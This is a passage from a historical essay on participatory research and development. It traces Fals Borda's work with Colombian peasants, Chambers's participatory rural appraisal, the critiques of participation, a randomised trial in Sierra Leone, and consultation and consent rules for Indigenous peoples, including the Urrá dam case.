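La Rosca's best-known partner was the National Association of Peasant Users, or ANUC. The government had sponsored ANUC to support agrarian reform, but President Misael Pastrana, who took office in 1970, began to dismantle the reform. The association split, and its radical wing began occupying large estates. Its members had first got their seats from the state, like Lugard's warrant chiefs, but they kept their organisation when the state turned against them. Fals Borda joined them on the Caribbean coast in 1972 and went to jail for taking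 part in their actions. He set up a local research group, the Fundación del Caribe, in Montería. It was made up largely of young activists from the towns, few of whom had any training in social science.

La Rosca insisted on "insertion", which meant that researchers had to belong to the struggle they studied. They were supposed to learn from working alongside people as well as from watching them.

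### The Red Bastion

Fals Borda's group also used what it called "critical recovery", or critical recuperation. Researchers looked for institutions that had once helped poor people resist landowners, and tried to revive them. Their first illustrated history, *Lomagrande* (1972), shows how this worked.

After 1918, Juana Julia Guzmán, a working-class woman from a peasant family, and Vicente Adamo, an Italian socialist, organised workers and peasants around Montería. They opposed a form of debt bondage called the *matrícula*, under which peasants had to work for a landowner in return for a small plot. Peasants occupied land at Lomagrande that local landlords wanted, farmed it as a socialist collective and named it the Baluarte Rojo, or Red Bastion.

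The researchers searched local archives and recorded Guzmán, by then an old woman, in a lively conversation with a group of peasants. Ulianov Chalarka, an artist who earned his living from portraits and pictures of saints, sketched while the storytellers talked. He showed his drawings to the peasants, who criticised them and added information. A committee of researchers and ANUC activists then laid out the pages as a comic, and ANUC approved the result before taking it to peasant assemblies for discussion. The comic's narrator was a young ANUC activist who had not witnessed any of the events. The peasants in the drawings resembled the land occupiers of the 1970s, so that readers could imagine themselves in the story.

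That same year, peasants occupied the hacienda La Antioqueña, near Montería. They named the land the Baluarte Vicente Adamo and set out to work it communally. They gave up the idea a few years later, apparently because they had never fully understood the purpose of a *baluarte*.

It is unclear whose idea the revival was. The sociologist León Zamosc, cited by Rappaport (2021) in *What was Research for the Peasants of Córdoba?*, argues that it came largely from Fals Borda's theory of history. Fals Borda thought capitalism had spread across the region from a few local enclaves, and he expected socialism to spread from the *baluartes* in the same way. But Guzmán was the first to suggest using the *baluarte* at La Antioqueña. The two accounts are compatible, since Guzmán, a veteran organiser, and Fals Borda could both have been enthusiastic about the collective, although the families on the land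 did not particularly want it.

### Alfonso Salgado's notebook

Fals Borda wrote that researchers and peasants should work together as "thinking and acting subjects", with neither exploiting the other. Rappaport, an anthropologist, studied his papers for more than a decade and interviewed surviving members of the Fundación. She had expected to find teams of peasant researchers like the Indigenous teams she had worked with in Cauca, in south-western Colombia, but she found very few.

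Alfonso Salgado, an ANUC leader, had been a day labourer and a lumberjack. In April 1973 he interviewed three old men in a settlement called Tuchín de Aguas Vivas and filled eleven pages of a tiny notebook. One of them, Rogelio Beltrán, told him he had borrowed a measure of rice to sow and had to repay five. When the harvest failed, his debt rose to ten measures, and the lender took land in payment. Beltrán eventually lost his farm and went to work with his three children for a large landowner, who gave him no severance pay. He was blind when Salgado met him, and wanted his son to join the peasants' movement.

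Fals Borda rewrote these notes in more elegant prose. He seems to have visited the settlement himself, and he added useful context, including the loss of the Indigenous reservation that Beltrán had left and the 900 hectares that the lender's family had accumulated. But the passage that Rappaport quotes omits the debt, and in it Beltrán sells up after a son persuades him that the farming is better elsewhere. Beltrán may have told Fals Borda this, or both stories may be partly true.

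By 1976 Fals Borda was using the interviews as evidence for a general "law of the three steps". Poor settlers clear a piece of forest and sell it cheaply. A middleman buys several such plots and joins them, and a big landowner then forces the middleman out. Fals Borda published the law in a booklet for peasant leaders and later in a four-volume history for academics. The law explains a lot about how haciendas grew, but it doesn't distinguish men who had left the Zenú, an Indigenous community, from other "poor settlers".

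Salgado made different use of what he had learned. His pamphlet *14 Questions about Political Economy* (1973) is written as a catechism, with questions such as who benefits from peasants' work and who counts as a subversive. It names no sources, but it still covers debt. Salgado warns that a "profiteer" will visit a man with a hectare of maize and offer him a little money before the harvest. Peasants liked the pamphlet. Salgado and some other leaders once travelled to a meeting without enough money to get home, and sold copies to pay for their food and fares.

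Rappaport's evidence gives a fairly clear picture of who did what:

| Stage | What peasants did | Who had most control |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing topics | ANUC's regional leaders and local activists helped to set the agenda | Shared at first; in practice, often the Fundación |
| Collecting evidence | Told their stories; a few, such as Salgado, interviewed others | The Fundación |
| Interpreting it | Debated the stories in workshops, acted them out and commented on drawings | Shared |
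| Writing and publishing | Narrated the comics and approved them; Salgado wrote his own pamphlet | Fals Borda and the Fundación |
| Using the results | Took up ideas such as the *baluarte*, or dropped them | Peasants and ANUC |

The Fundación had practical reasons for doing so much of the research itself. Most peasants could not read, and those who farmed all day and organised in the evening had little time to search archives. Norwegian metalworkers, who wrote large parts of their own reports, had been to school and had a union to organise their studies. Fals Borda and Libreros wrote a manual for peasant researchers in 1974, but they expected peasants to need outside help for a long time. Repression and quarrels on the left ended the collaboration later that year.

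Rappaport is more generous to the Fundación than her findings might suggest. She thinks academics define research too narrowly if they mean only systematic data collection. For peasants it also included remembering together, arguing about what had happened and deciding what to do next. This is a good reason to take Salgado's pamphlet seriously, but a weaker answer to the complaint about control, because the people who argued in the workshops still did not decide what Fals Borda published. Her sources may lead her to underestimate the workshop participants, though, because almost all the peasant leaders had died before she began, and the surviving papers come mainly from people who wrote things down.

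La Rosca used a technique called "systematic devolution" to return results to people in forms that suited their schooling, including comics, puppet shows and radio programmes. Peasants in Córdoba got something back and had some say in what the research was for, so it was not extractive in the way Stavenhagen had complained about. Salgado took notes for a movement that he helped to lead, unlike the young Japanese Americans at Poston, who had taken notes for the administration that held them. The Fundación only partly met Jones's stricter standard, under which the group itself chooses the questions.

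### Tanzania, India and Cartagena

Researchers in other countries had begun similar work without direction from Colombia. Fals Borda's 2007 retrospective, *La Investigación-Acción en convergencias disciplinarias*, lists several beginnings in the 1970s, including Freire's and Stavenhagen's. In Tanzania, the Finnish researcher Marja-Liisa Swantz opened the study of local life to local people. She described the exchange between researchers and villagers as "two-way educative communication", which resembles systematic devolution but puts more weight on what the researcher has to learn.

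Bhoomi Sena, or Land Army, was a movement of Adivasi (Indigenous) people in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Its members fought to recover land and to free labourers bound to their landlords by debt. Fals Borda calls De Silva, Wignaraja and Rahman its "organic intellectuals", the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's term for thinkers who come out of a class and speak for it. The term somewhat overstates Anisur Rahman's place in the movement, since he was an economist from Bangladesh. Bhoomi Sena already existed when these researchers came to study it, so they cannot take credit for inventing its methods.

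In April 1977 Fals Borda brought people from several of these efforts together for four days in Cartagena, on Colombia's Caribbean coast. Nearly 130 delegates came, including Budd Hall, a Canadian who had worked on participatory research in Tanzania. According to UNESCO Chair CBRSR, Fals Borda chose the region because intellectuals and officials in Bogotá ignored the lives of its African-Caribbean people. Torres Carrillo, in *Génesis y legado de la investigación (acción) participativa*, treats the meeting as the public presentation of PAR, which had been developing for at least two decades.

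### From "by" to "with"

Fals Borda was still calling his method "militant action research" in 1977. La Rosca had closed two years earlier, after long conflicts with Maoists and divisions within ANUC, and he had begun to criticise his work there. He admitted that his early action research had been ambiguous in its concepts and methods.

A deeper criticism was that militant researchers knew where the discussion ought to end before it began, because they were supposed to start from what peasants already thought and lead them by stages to "revolutionary class consciousness". Alfredo Molano, who had worked closely with La Rosca, called this a kind of "profane evangelisation", a pointed phrase given how many of the organisation's members were Presbyterians. Even when peasants led the occupation of a hacienda, somebody else might have written the theory of why they were doing it. Jones had made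 the same objection to Stavenhagen.

*In search of the ontology of participation in Participatory Action Research* (Díaz-Arévalo, 2022) dates the shift in Fals Borda's thinking from participation "by" the people to participation "with" them to 1977–1980. Fals Borda stopped centring his method on historical materialism, Marx's theory that economic relations drive history. He now wanted research to draw on people's wisdom and creativity, and to support them in analysing their own situation and acting on it. Díaz-Arévalo also stresses that Fals Borda developed these ideas with other people, while similar kinds of research were emerging elsewhere.

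Mature PAR kept many of the techniques the Fundación had used in Córdoba, including comics, drama, family papers and the recovery of local history. The change was mostly a promise that researchers and communities would produce knowledge together, without a predetermined conclusion. This promise had become central to PAR by 1991, when Fals Borda and Rahman published a book whose subtitle referred to breaking the monopoly on knowledge. Finding out how often researchers kept the promise would require going through the papers of those later projects, as Rappaport did with Fals Borda's.

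### What came from Lewin

PAR takes the name "action research" from Kurt Lewin, along with the general idea that one can learn about a situation by trying to change it. Fals Borda acknowledged this influence in 2007 when he said that PAR had moved away from Lewin's "first psycho-social school". He had taken his doctorate in the United States, where he could easily have encountered Lewin's ideas. If Lewin got some of those ideas from Collier, then PAR on the Colombian coast has a tenuous link to the Bureau of Indian Affairs.

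Very little of what La Rosca did can have come from Kurt Lewin. Its members took "insertion" partly from activist theologians, and their idea of working "from the masses – to the masses" from Mao. They also took a working method from Marx and, following the Peruvian writer José Carlos Mariátegui, tried to adapt it to rural Colombia. In *Experiencias teorico practicas*, Fals Borda adds the philosopher Edmund Husserl's idea of lived experience, which reached him through the Spanish writer José Ortega y Gasset. The cycle of inquiry, reflection and action looks like Lewin's, but it may have come from the "see, judge, act" method that the Belgian priest Joseph Cardijn devised for young workers. Catholic activists in Colombia were already using that method.

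Freire developed conscientisation through teaching, and Bhoomi Sena grew out of a fight over land. The evidence does not show that either came from Lewin, and participatory research does not have a single colonial origin. Fals Borda's career passed through institutions with foreign sponsors, including a university department tied to American development policy and a church with American missionaries. These links help to explain his training and funding, but he built his method largely in reaction against the kind of social science he had been taught there.

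This also complicates Cooke's argument that the World Bank's participatory methods go back to Collier through action research. PAR was already spreading through United Nations agencies by the time the Bank set up its participation team, so officials could have learned about participation from Fals Borda's colleagues as easily as from Lewin's.

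## Participation in foreign aid and the tests of its results, 1980–2026

Robert Chambers, the best-known advocate of participation in foreign aid, began his career as a colonial official. He went to Kenya in early 1958 as a district officer and spent two and a half years on grazing schemes for the Samburu. The British thought the Samburu were ruining their land by overgrazing, much as Collier's staff had thought of the Navajo. Chambers said in an interview, *Robert Chambers* (Biekart and Gasper 2013), that the schemes collapsed as soon as he left. The Samburu kept the new water supplies, which made it easier for them to overgraze.

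Chambers then trained African administrators and moved into research. In the 1960s a colleague, Jon Moris, pointed out that Chambers took management's side on every issue. Chambers came to agree, and said that having too much power as a colonial administrator had left him "disabled". In the 1970s he spent two days trying to map the wells in an Indian village and failed. Years later, farmers in a similar village drew their own map in 25 minutes and marked which wells were working.

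### Handing over the stick

Farmers drew that map as part of participatory rural appraisal (PRA), a set of methods villagers use to study their own situation and plan what to do about it. Chambers promoted PRA but says he did not invent it. PRA grew out of rapid rural appraisal, which researchers developed in the late 1970s because they distrusted the two usual ways of learning about villages, short visits and questionnaire surveys. Officials on short visits mostly met better-off men who lived near a road, and surveys took so long that the reports were often too late to use. Rapid appraisal was quicker than a survey and took villagers' knowledge seriously, but outsiders still took the information away to analyse. Chambers (1994), in *The Origins and Practice of Participatory Rural Appraisal*, calls this "extractive".

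In 1988 teams in Kenya's Machakos District and in the Indian state of Gujarat began to do appraisals with villagers. These are some of the methods that practitioners were using by 1994:

| Method | What villagers do | What it can help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Social map | Draw the village's houses on the ground or on paper and mark who lives in them | Whom to include in later discussions |
| Well-being ranking | Sort households by their own idea of who is well off | Who should benefit from a programme for the poor |
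| Transect walk | Lead outsiders across the land, discussing soils, crops and water | Which problems to work on |
| Seasonal calendar | Show how rain, work, food and debt change over the year | When people most need food, credit or labour |
| Matrix scoring | Use seeds or stones to score crops or trees on several qualities | What to plant |

The methods work best in sequence. In one example, villagers map a degraded forest, count the surviving roots in sample plots, and use the count to work out how many trees to plant. They then debate which species they want and how many of each the nursery should grow. Foresters used to do most of this work alone.

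Chambers (1994), in *Participatory Rural Appraisal (PRA)*, describes the change as "handing over the stick", meaning that the facilitator starts an activity and then sits back or walks away. Everyone present, including people who cannot read, can see and correct a map drawn on the ground, whereas questionnaire answers stay in the interviewer's papers. Chambers thought experts had missed villagers' abilities because they lectured and interrupted them, and because people treated as incapable behaved that way. He therefore considered the manners of outsiders more important than the methods.

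Chambers's diagnosis differs from that of Arnstein, who thought that people without power could not participate until they gained some. An official can treat villagers politely and still control the budget. *The Devil's in the Theory*, a critique of Chambers's work, argues that his concern with practice and personal behaviour left PRA with too little theory of power. Chambers does have a good example of villagers taking over the process. The Aga Khan Rural Support Programme in India had trained village volunteers, and other villages began inviting them to run appraisals. One volunteer wrote to tell the programme's staff that an appraisal was about to take place and "you do not need to come".

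The origins of participatory rural appraisal (PRA) offer little support for Cooke's argument that participatory methods in aid go back to Collier. Chambers traces PRA to Freire's teaching, applied anthropology, research on farming, rapid appraisal and agroecosystem analysis. Gordon Conway and his colleagues developed this last method in Thailand from 1978 to study farms as ecological systems, and many of PRA's maps and diagrams came from their work. Chambers also mentions participatory action research, which took part of its name from Lewin, but says that activist research of this kind gave PRA more concepts than methods.

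By early 1994 PRA had reached at least 40 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. In Pakistan, the charity ActionAid had used well-being ranking with 38,000 people. There were still few evaluations. The most systematic, in 1993, compared six areas of a Kenyan soil conservation programme. Results such as maize yields and the return of springs were consistently best in the area where work had begun with a PRA, and worst in a showcase area run without participation. But six areas are very few, nobody had assigned the methods at random, and one of the evaluators, Jules Pretty, belonged to a London institute that was spreading PRA through training workshops.

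Chambers expected agencies to misuse the name. In *Paradigm Shifts and the Practice of Participatory Research and Development*, also from 1994, he distinguishes three uses of "participation": a label to make a project look good, a way to get local labour and resources, and a process through which people take command.

### Colonial officers in the aid business

Like Chambers, many other officials moved from colonial administration to development work. In *From colonialism to development* (2006), Uma Kothari used the personal accounts of some who became aid consultants. She argues that coming from the West gave them status in both jobs, first as representatives of a colonial power and then of a donor.

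An interview in the British Diplomatic Oral History Programme's collection (2022) outlines the career of an official named Buist. He joined the Colonial Office's East Africa department in 1952 and worked for the Kenyan government from 1954 to 1956, during the war against Mau Mau. In 1961 he moved to the Department of Technical Co-operation, which handled aid to newly independent countries. By 1973 he headed the South Asia department of the Ministry of Overseas Development, and he later became one of the senior civil servants responsible for British aid.

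These careers are documented descent in the strict sense. They are hardly surprising, since few other people in Britain in 1961 had experience of governing in East Africa. But a career does not show which practices a person carried over. Chambers brought a habit of siding with management, took more than a decade to notice it, and then became known for trying to reverse it. Kothari chose people because they had made this move, so their accounts cannot show what share of people working in aid had done so. She also says that development is not always neo-colonial, and that people of more varied race, class and gender have since entered the field.

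Historians have reached a similar view of aid as a whole. Hodge (2016) reports in *Writing the History of Development* that recent work traces many of aid's concerns to colonial programmes, such as the Dutch "Ethical Policies" of the early twentieth century in what is now Indonesia. It also finds that colonial officials disagreed about what development should be. An aid consultant of the 1970s could therefore have inherited any of several colonial traditions, some of which had nothing to do with participation.

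### Ownership with the terms already set

In the 1980s and 1990s the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent to indebted governments on condition that they cut public spending, sold state enterprises and devalued their currencies. Lenders called this structural adjustment. According to SARPN's *Reducing poverty or repeating mistakes*, a civil society critique, the two lenders changed their approach in 1999 after growing public criticism and now wanted each country to "own" its policies.

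According to Dijkstra and Komives, a government that wanted debt relief under the main scheme for heavily indebted poor countries had to write a Poverty Reduction Strategy Paper with the participation of civil society. The same requirement applied to all low-income countries that wanted cheap loans from the IMF or cheap credits from the World Bank. The lenders expected the strategies to have broad national support and set out long-term results.

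A government could hardly show its ownership by refusing to write the paper, because it would lose the money. The Institute of Development Studies at the University of Sussex, where Chambers worked, reviewed the process for the British aid ministry in 2001 and found that lenders, governments and civil society each interpreted participation differently. One view was that it would produce a more effective strategy, and another was that it would give people outside government a say in policy.

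People who hoped for such a say were often disappointed. An article in Alliance magazine said civil society's greatest disappointment was probably that macroeconomic policy appeared to be discussed separately from the strategy papers. Charities could discuss what would help the poor, but the lenders and the government seemed to decide economic policy elsewhere. The campaign group World Development Movement was more critical in *Poverty Reduction Strategy Papers Investigated* (2001). It found that little had changed since structural adjustment, and that the strategies still promoted privatisation and liberalisation, left out land reform, and involved civil society in unsatisfactory ways. The group was hostile to the lenders and wrote only two years after the policy began, so its report is better evidence about the first papers than about later ones.

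Anyone who lends money at low interest can reasonably set terms, and charities have no better claim than an elected government to decide a country's exchange rate. These arguments justify attaching conditions to loans, but not calling the result national ownership. The arrangement resembles Collier's Act, under which tribes wrote constitutions that the Secretary of the Interior had to approve. Like the tribes, governments gained something by taking part. But the tribes lived under the jurisdiction of the United States, whereas indebted governments were dealing with outside creditors and could refuse their terms, though doing so had serious consequences.

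### The argument over tyranny

By 2001 almost every aid agency said it favoured participation. That year Cooke and Kothari published *Participation: The New Tyranny?*, a collection of essays which argued that participatory development could itself lead to an "unjust and illegitimate exercise of power".

Some essays argued that donors kept control of the important decisions while making a display of local involvement. Others dealt with what happened inside the village meeting. Cooke used social psychology to explain how a group can reach a decision that its members would not have made separately. In the "Abilene paradox", everyone goes along with a plan that nobody wants because each person thinks the others want it. Groups may also take bigger risks than individuals would, or stop voicing doubts to stay united. The agreement that pleases a facilitator may result from one of these effects.

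Kothari was concerned about the facilitators' control and the pressure to agree. A map drawn in public records what people are willing to say in front of their neighbours and a visitor with money. A woman who thinks the headman has taken her brother's field is unlikely to draw the boundary where she believes it should be. The facilitator then takes a copy of the map to the office, where the headman's version is treated as "local knowledge".

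David Mosse, an anthropologist who had worked on a British-funded farming project in western India, wrote that villagers told the project they needed what they thought it could supply. The project then reported that its plans reflected local demand. Dube had seen much the same in the 1950s, when villagers picked useful items from the government's list. Neither case shows that the villagers were deceived, since asking a tree-planting project for trees is sensible if the alternative is to get nothing. But the request is weak evidence that they wanted trees more than, say, a road.

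Alliance magazine's review called the title self-consciously provocative and said the book was presented as a "full-frontal assault" on the orthodoxy that development programmes need participation. The essays describe believable ways for participation to go wrong but are much weaker on how often it does. The argument from group psychology also applies to juries, union branches and boards of directors, so it cannot show that village appraisals are especially tyrannical. Village appraisals differ because the outsider who runs the meeting often represents the funders.

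Samuel Hickey and Giles Mohan answered with another collection, *Participation: From Tyranny to Transformation?* (2004). They accepted much of the criticism of aid projects but argued that participation could still change who held power, and was more likely to do so when it helped marginalised people secure rights as citizens and was part of a wider political movement. A villager who can vote out the council, or who belongs to a landless labourers' union, does not depend on a facilitator's willingness to listen. Kerala, where Namboodiripad had wanted to combine village councils with peasants' organisations in the 1950s, is a plausible example of such participation. From 1996 a left-wing state government there gave local councils control of more than a third of its development budget.

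If Hickey and Mohan are right, participation is most likely to work as part of a political movement, which is the form aid agencies are least able to arrange. A foreign donor cannot easily create such a movement, and the government that receives the aid may not want one.

Chambers declined invitations to reply to the critics because he feared a "bottomless bearpit of erudite contestation". He told Biekart and Gasper that Hickey and Mohan had answered the book well. He thought some academic critics knew little about the methods and had assumed that practitioners did not notice when men dominated a meeting. But he agreed with many complaints about poor training and mechanical use of PRA, and had made them himself. Above all, he trusted that experience would settle the dispute.

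Chambers's later work on sanitation makes Cooke's worry about group pressure more concrete. Community-led total sanitation, which Kamal Kar developed in Bangladesh around 2000, uses PRA maps to show where people defecate. Facilitators may also put excrement beside food to show flies moving between them. After two or three hours, people usually reach what Chambers calls the "ignition moment", when they decide open defecation has to stop. They then build latrines without a subsidy. When people raise cultural objections, Chambers blames poor facilitation and suggests that facilitators tell them they are free to go on as before, then walk away.

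The method deliberately uses disgust and embarrassment to make a group change its behaviour. Like Creech Jones's instructions for arousing initiative, it treats an objection as a sign that the officials' technique needs work. But the facilitator leaves, unlike a district officer, and there is a strong reason for the pressure, since one family's habits can infect another family's children. The method also gave some governments a reason to refuse donors. According to Chambers, Mali, Mauritania, Ghana and Nigeria turned down money from large agencies because it came with subsidies for latrines.

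People who have used PRA for decades still disagree about how far its faults come from the method itself. In *Robert Chambers' ox* (2014), John McKinnon, who had carried out or observed more than a hundred participatory exercises in Asia and the Pacific, remains convinced that the method works. But he says that events soon afterwards undermine the results so often that these events should count as part of the phenomenon. Participatory Methods' *From an article to a world view* (2026) reports that PRA became diluted as it spread and people used it for different ends. Some practitioners call the worst of this diluted practice "facipulation".

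### A trial in Sierra Leone

The World Bank spent $85 billion over two decades on "community-driven development", in which villages receive grants to choose, carry out and manage their own projects. In *Localizing Development*, two Bank economists, Mansuri and Rao (2013), reviewed the evidence on participatory projects. They distinguished "organic" participation, which civic activists start themselves, from "induced" participation, which governments and donors promote. In most of the Bank-funded projects they examined, local context received too little attention and monitoring was weak. They concluded that participatory projects could not make up for a weak state and needed strong support from the centre to be effective.

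Weak monitoring makes it hard to tell what participation has achieved. One of the best attempts to find out is a randomised trial of GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio), a programme that Sierra Leone's government ran with World Bank support. Researchers randomly assigned half of 236 poor rural communities in two districts to the programme, while the other half received no assistance. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Community Driven Development in Sierra Leone* gives the original sample as 2,832 households.

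Between 2005 and 2009 each programme village received about $5,000, or roughly $100 per household. Facilitators helped each village set up a development committee that had to include women and young men, and trained its members to choose projects democratically. Their visits added up to about six months of support for each village. The villages built latrines, community centres and cement floors for drying crops, or helped people start trades such as carpentry. Staff checked that villages followed the inclusion rules, and most did, so this was a fair test of participation as the donors understood it.

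In 2005 the researchers agreed on twelve hypotheses with the programme's staff. Three concerned what they called "hardware" (projects, public goods and economic activity), and nine concerned "software", such as trust, collective action and the inclusion of marginalised people. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2011) reported the first results, and *Long Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2021) reported a 2016 follow-up in all 236 communities.

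| Difference between programme villages and the others | 2009 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware (standard deviations) | 0.298 | 0.204 |
| Software (standard deviations) | 0.028, not distinguishable from zero | 0.062 |
| Share of villages with a development committee | 40 percentage points higher | 17 percentage points higher |

A standard deviation measures how widely villages typically differ. If their scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations moves a village from the middle of the comparison group to about the 58th percentile, and an effect of 0.06 moves it to about the 52nd.

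The programme left villages with more useful things, and about two-thirds of the gain remained seven years later. But it did very little to change who made decisions. In the short run, women and other marginalised groups were no more involved in local affairs. The programme also had no effect on elite capture, in which powerful people take the benefits, although there was little of it to begin with. This offers some reassurance that the grants did not strengthen local bosses.

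On the measures collected the same way in both years, the software effect was 0.086 in 2009 and 0.064 in 2016. Without this restriction, the effect appears to have doubled, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers could not afford household surveys in 2016. Programme villages therefore probably had a slight advantage all along, which Casey and colleagues think is too small to matter much in practice.

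The hardware results do not show that participation caused the gains. Villages that received money did better than villages that received none, but they might have done as well if an engineer had chosen the projects. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test this. They point out that nearly half of a set of donor-built wells in Kenya had stopped working within a decade. This makes the persistence of the gains in Sierra Leone look good, but wells in another country are a loose comparison.

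GoBifo's first phase cost about $2 million, of which roughly $590,000 went to grants for 118 villages. In the second phase, from 2010, 60 villages received another $1,300 each, about $78,000 in all, but the cost came to nearly $3 million because staff stayed on the payroll for years. The evaluation report still describes GoBifo as a reasonable way to provide local public goods at low cost. It is harder to judge whether the facilitation was worth paying for, since its purpose was to change how villages made decisions.

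The fate of the committees bears on whether a panel would survive if its convener lost patience. By 2016 most of the direct funding had ended, and the programme's effect on the number of committees had shrunk by more than half. But about 43 per cent of the villages outside the programme also had a development committee, so villagers did not always need a donor to form one.

Experiments in Afghanistan, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of Congo also found little short-run change in local institutions. Casey's 2018 review of experiments in several countries concluded that community-driven development delivers infrastructure but has little discernible effect on institutions, at least in the short run. An eight-year follow-up in Congo found that some of the infrastructure had lasted but found no effect on services, economic welfare, inclusion or institutions.

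This evidence supports *The New Tyranny?* on one point, that induced participation rarely changes who holds power. It does not support the idea that induced participation usually makes things worse. It also does not test Hickey and Mohan's claim, because a trial of donor grants cannot randomly assign villages to a political movement.

Before analysing the 2016 data, the researchers asked 126 experts to predict the results. Policymakers in Sierra Leone expected an effect on institutions of about 0.25 standard deviations, roughly four times the actual effect, while nearly half of the academics expected no effect. The experts' predictions were least accurate for a competition in which communities wrote a technical three-page proposal for a $2,500 grant from their district council. They predicted that 42 per cent of communities would enter, and one thought the sum was too small to be worth the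 effort, but 98 per cent entered. Communities that had never had a facilitator were as likely to apply as those that had.

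## Consultation and consent in projects on Indigenous land, 1957–2026

A village in Sierra Leone could have refused GoBifo's money and been no worse off, but a people whose river the government plans to dam cannot opt out, because the water will reach them whether or not they attend the meetings. The first treaty on Indigenous peoples, adopted in 1957, offered them little protection because it assumed they would not remain separate peoples for long.

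### From integration to consent

That treaty was Convention 107 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions jointly write labour standards. The convention aimed at the "progressive integration" of Indigenous peoples into the national community. Governments were to seek their collaboration and give them opportunities to develop their initiative. Creech Jones had given the governors of Britain's African colonies similar instructions nine years earlier. A government could not move people off their land without their free consent, except for national security, economic development or the people's own health. Most dams and mines count as economic development, so the exception covered the cases where people were most likely to refuse.

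*Ethnicity.gov* (Rodríguez-Garavito, 2011) examines the rules that succeeded this treaty and how they worked in Colombia and other Latin American countries. Rodríguez-Garavito reports that by 1986 the ILO's experts had agreed to drop integration but disagreed on what should replace it. The World Council of Indigenous Peoples wanted Indigenous peoples to control their own economic and social conditions. Employers' delegates accepted "participation" but objected to anything based on self-determination, a people's right to govern itself. The ILO's staff then drafted a duty to "seek the consent" of Indigenous peoples. Many governments and employers resisted, so before the final conference in 1989 the staff changed this to a duty to consult them.

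The result was Convention 169. A state that ratifies it must consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, through their own representative institutions, before it adopts measures that may affect them directly or lets anyone look for minerals on their land. The state has to aim for agreement but can go ahead without it. It needs people's free and informed consent to relocate them, but if they refuse, it can still move them after a special procedure, such as a public inquiry where they can put their case. Only twenty-two countries, most of them in Latin America, had ratified the convention when Rodríguez-Garavito wrote. Canada and the United States have never ratified it.

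Indigenous organisations kept pressing for consent at the United Nations, where a working group had produced a draft declaration in 1994. Governments mostly resisted a consent requirement over the next eleven years of talks, which nearly collapsed in 2005. The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, though all four later endorsed it. The declaration is not a treaty, so it does not bind states as Convention 169 does.

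Under the Declaration, states must consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their free, prior and informed consent before approving projects that affect their land. Convention 169 had already set "agreement or consent" as the aim of consultation, though Rodríguez-Garavito considers the Declaration's requirement an advance. The advance is clearer for relocation, where the Declaration requires consent and allows no alternative procedure.

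| Rule | What a state must do before approving a dam or mine | If the people refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Convention 107 (1957) | Seek their collaboration | The state can proceed, and can move them for economic development |
| Convention 169 (1989) | Consult in good faith and aim for agreement | The state can proceed, but needs a special procedure to move them |
| UN Declaration (2007) | Consult in order to obtain their consent | The state may not move them; the text does not clearly bar other projects |
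| Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2007) | Consult, and obtain consent for large projects with profound effects | The state may not approve such a large project |

The last rule comes from the Saramaka people's case against Suriname. In 2009 Colombia's Constitutional Court took a similar view when it suspended a copper project. The following year Ecuador's Constitutional Court upheld a mining law that the country's main Indigenous organisation had challenged for lack of consultation. Both countries had ratified Convention 169, so how much a refusal counted depended a good deal on which court heard the case. Governments can also avoid the question by denying that a project overlaps Indigenous land, as officials in Bolivia, Colombia and Peru have done.

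### Canada's sliding scale

Canadian courts derive a duty to consult from the constitution's protection of Aboriginal and treaty rights. In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a government has this duty when it knows, or ought to know, that its plans might harm a right that an Indigenous people claims, even if the people have not yet proved the claim. How deeply the government must consult depends on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the possible harm.

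Suppose a province wants to replace a small bridge on an existing logging road. A First Nation says its ancestors hunted in the valley, but it has little evidence of this, and the new bridge would hardly disturb the animals. The claim is weak and the harm would be minor. The province has to notify the nation, give it the relevant information and discuss any concerns it raises in reply. A letter, a set of plans and a meeting might be enough.

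The Haida had a strong claim. They had lived on Haida Gwaii, islands off the coast of British Columbia, since long before Europeans arrived, and red cedar was central to their culture. The province had transferred a licence to log there, and old-growth cedar takes centuries to replace. In a case like this, deep consultation may give the people a chance to make submissions, a formal part in the decision, and written reasons showing how their concerns affected it. The court added that the province might well have to change its plans.

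Even deep consultation does not give people a veto. On the same day, the court decided the case of the Taku River Tlingit, who also had a fairly strong claim. They had taken part in the environmental assessment of a mine and its access road for three and a half years, and still objected to the road. The court ruled that British Columbia had consulted them properly, and the approval stood. But once a people has proved title to its land in court, the government needs its consent or must convince a court that it has sufficient justification for overriding a refusal. The Tsilhqot'in of British Columbia proved title in 2014, after more than two decades of litigation.

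Arnstein put consultation on the fourth rung of her ladder because nobody had to act on what residents said. The Canadian duty to consult is somewhat stronger, since a judge can make a government start again. *B.C. court finds province didn't properly consult First Nation* (Chiang, 2026) reports an example. British Columbia had declared a gold mine approved in 2014 "substantially started", so the mine did not need a new environmental assessment. In June 2026 the provincial Supreme Court found that the government had not properly consulted the Tsetsaut Skii km Lax Ha Nation before making this declaration. The judge sent the decision back to the environment ministry and gave the nation 90 days to make submissions. The ministry may still reach the same conclusion.

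The government also makes the first assessment of how strong a claim is and how much harm a project will do. It has an interest in keeping both estimates low, particularly if it wants the project. To challenge the assessment, a people must first find out that it exists and then find the money to go to court.

### The Urrá dam

In mid-2010 Rodríguez-Garavito attended a meeting of the Embera-Katío people at a jungle school in northern Colombia. Armed groups had laid mines in the hills where the Embera hunted, and paramilitaries patrolled a few kilometres away. An Embera leader's slide presentation on the people's troubles dealt mostly with court rulings, deadlines and who could legally represent them. Rodríguez-Garavito observed other consultations and interviewed 88 people, including Indigenous leaders, officials and company advisers, to understand how a struggle for survival had turned into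 a discussion of legal procedure.

The Embera lived on the upper Sinú river in Córdoba, where Fals Borda had worked with the peasant movement in the 1970s. In the early 1990s a company built the Urrá dam there, against their will. Colombia had ratified Convention 169, but neither the government nor the company consulted them. On 10 November 1998 the Constitutional Court ruled that this had violated their rights. By then the company had diverted the river and flooded part of their land, so the court ordered it to pay each Embera person a monthly subsidy for food and transport for twenty years. In 2010 the subsidy was about eighty dollars.

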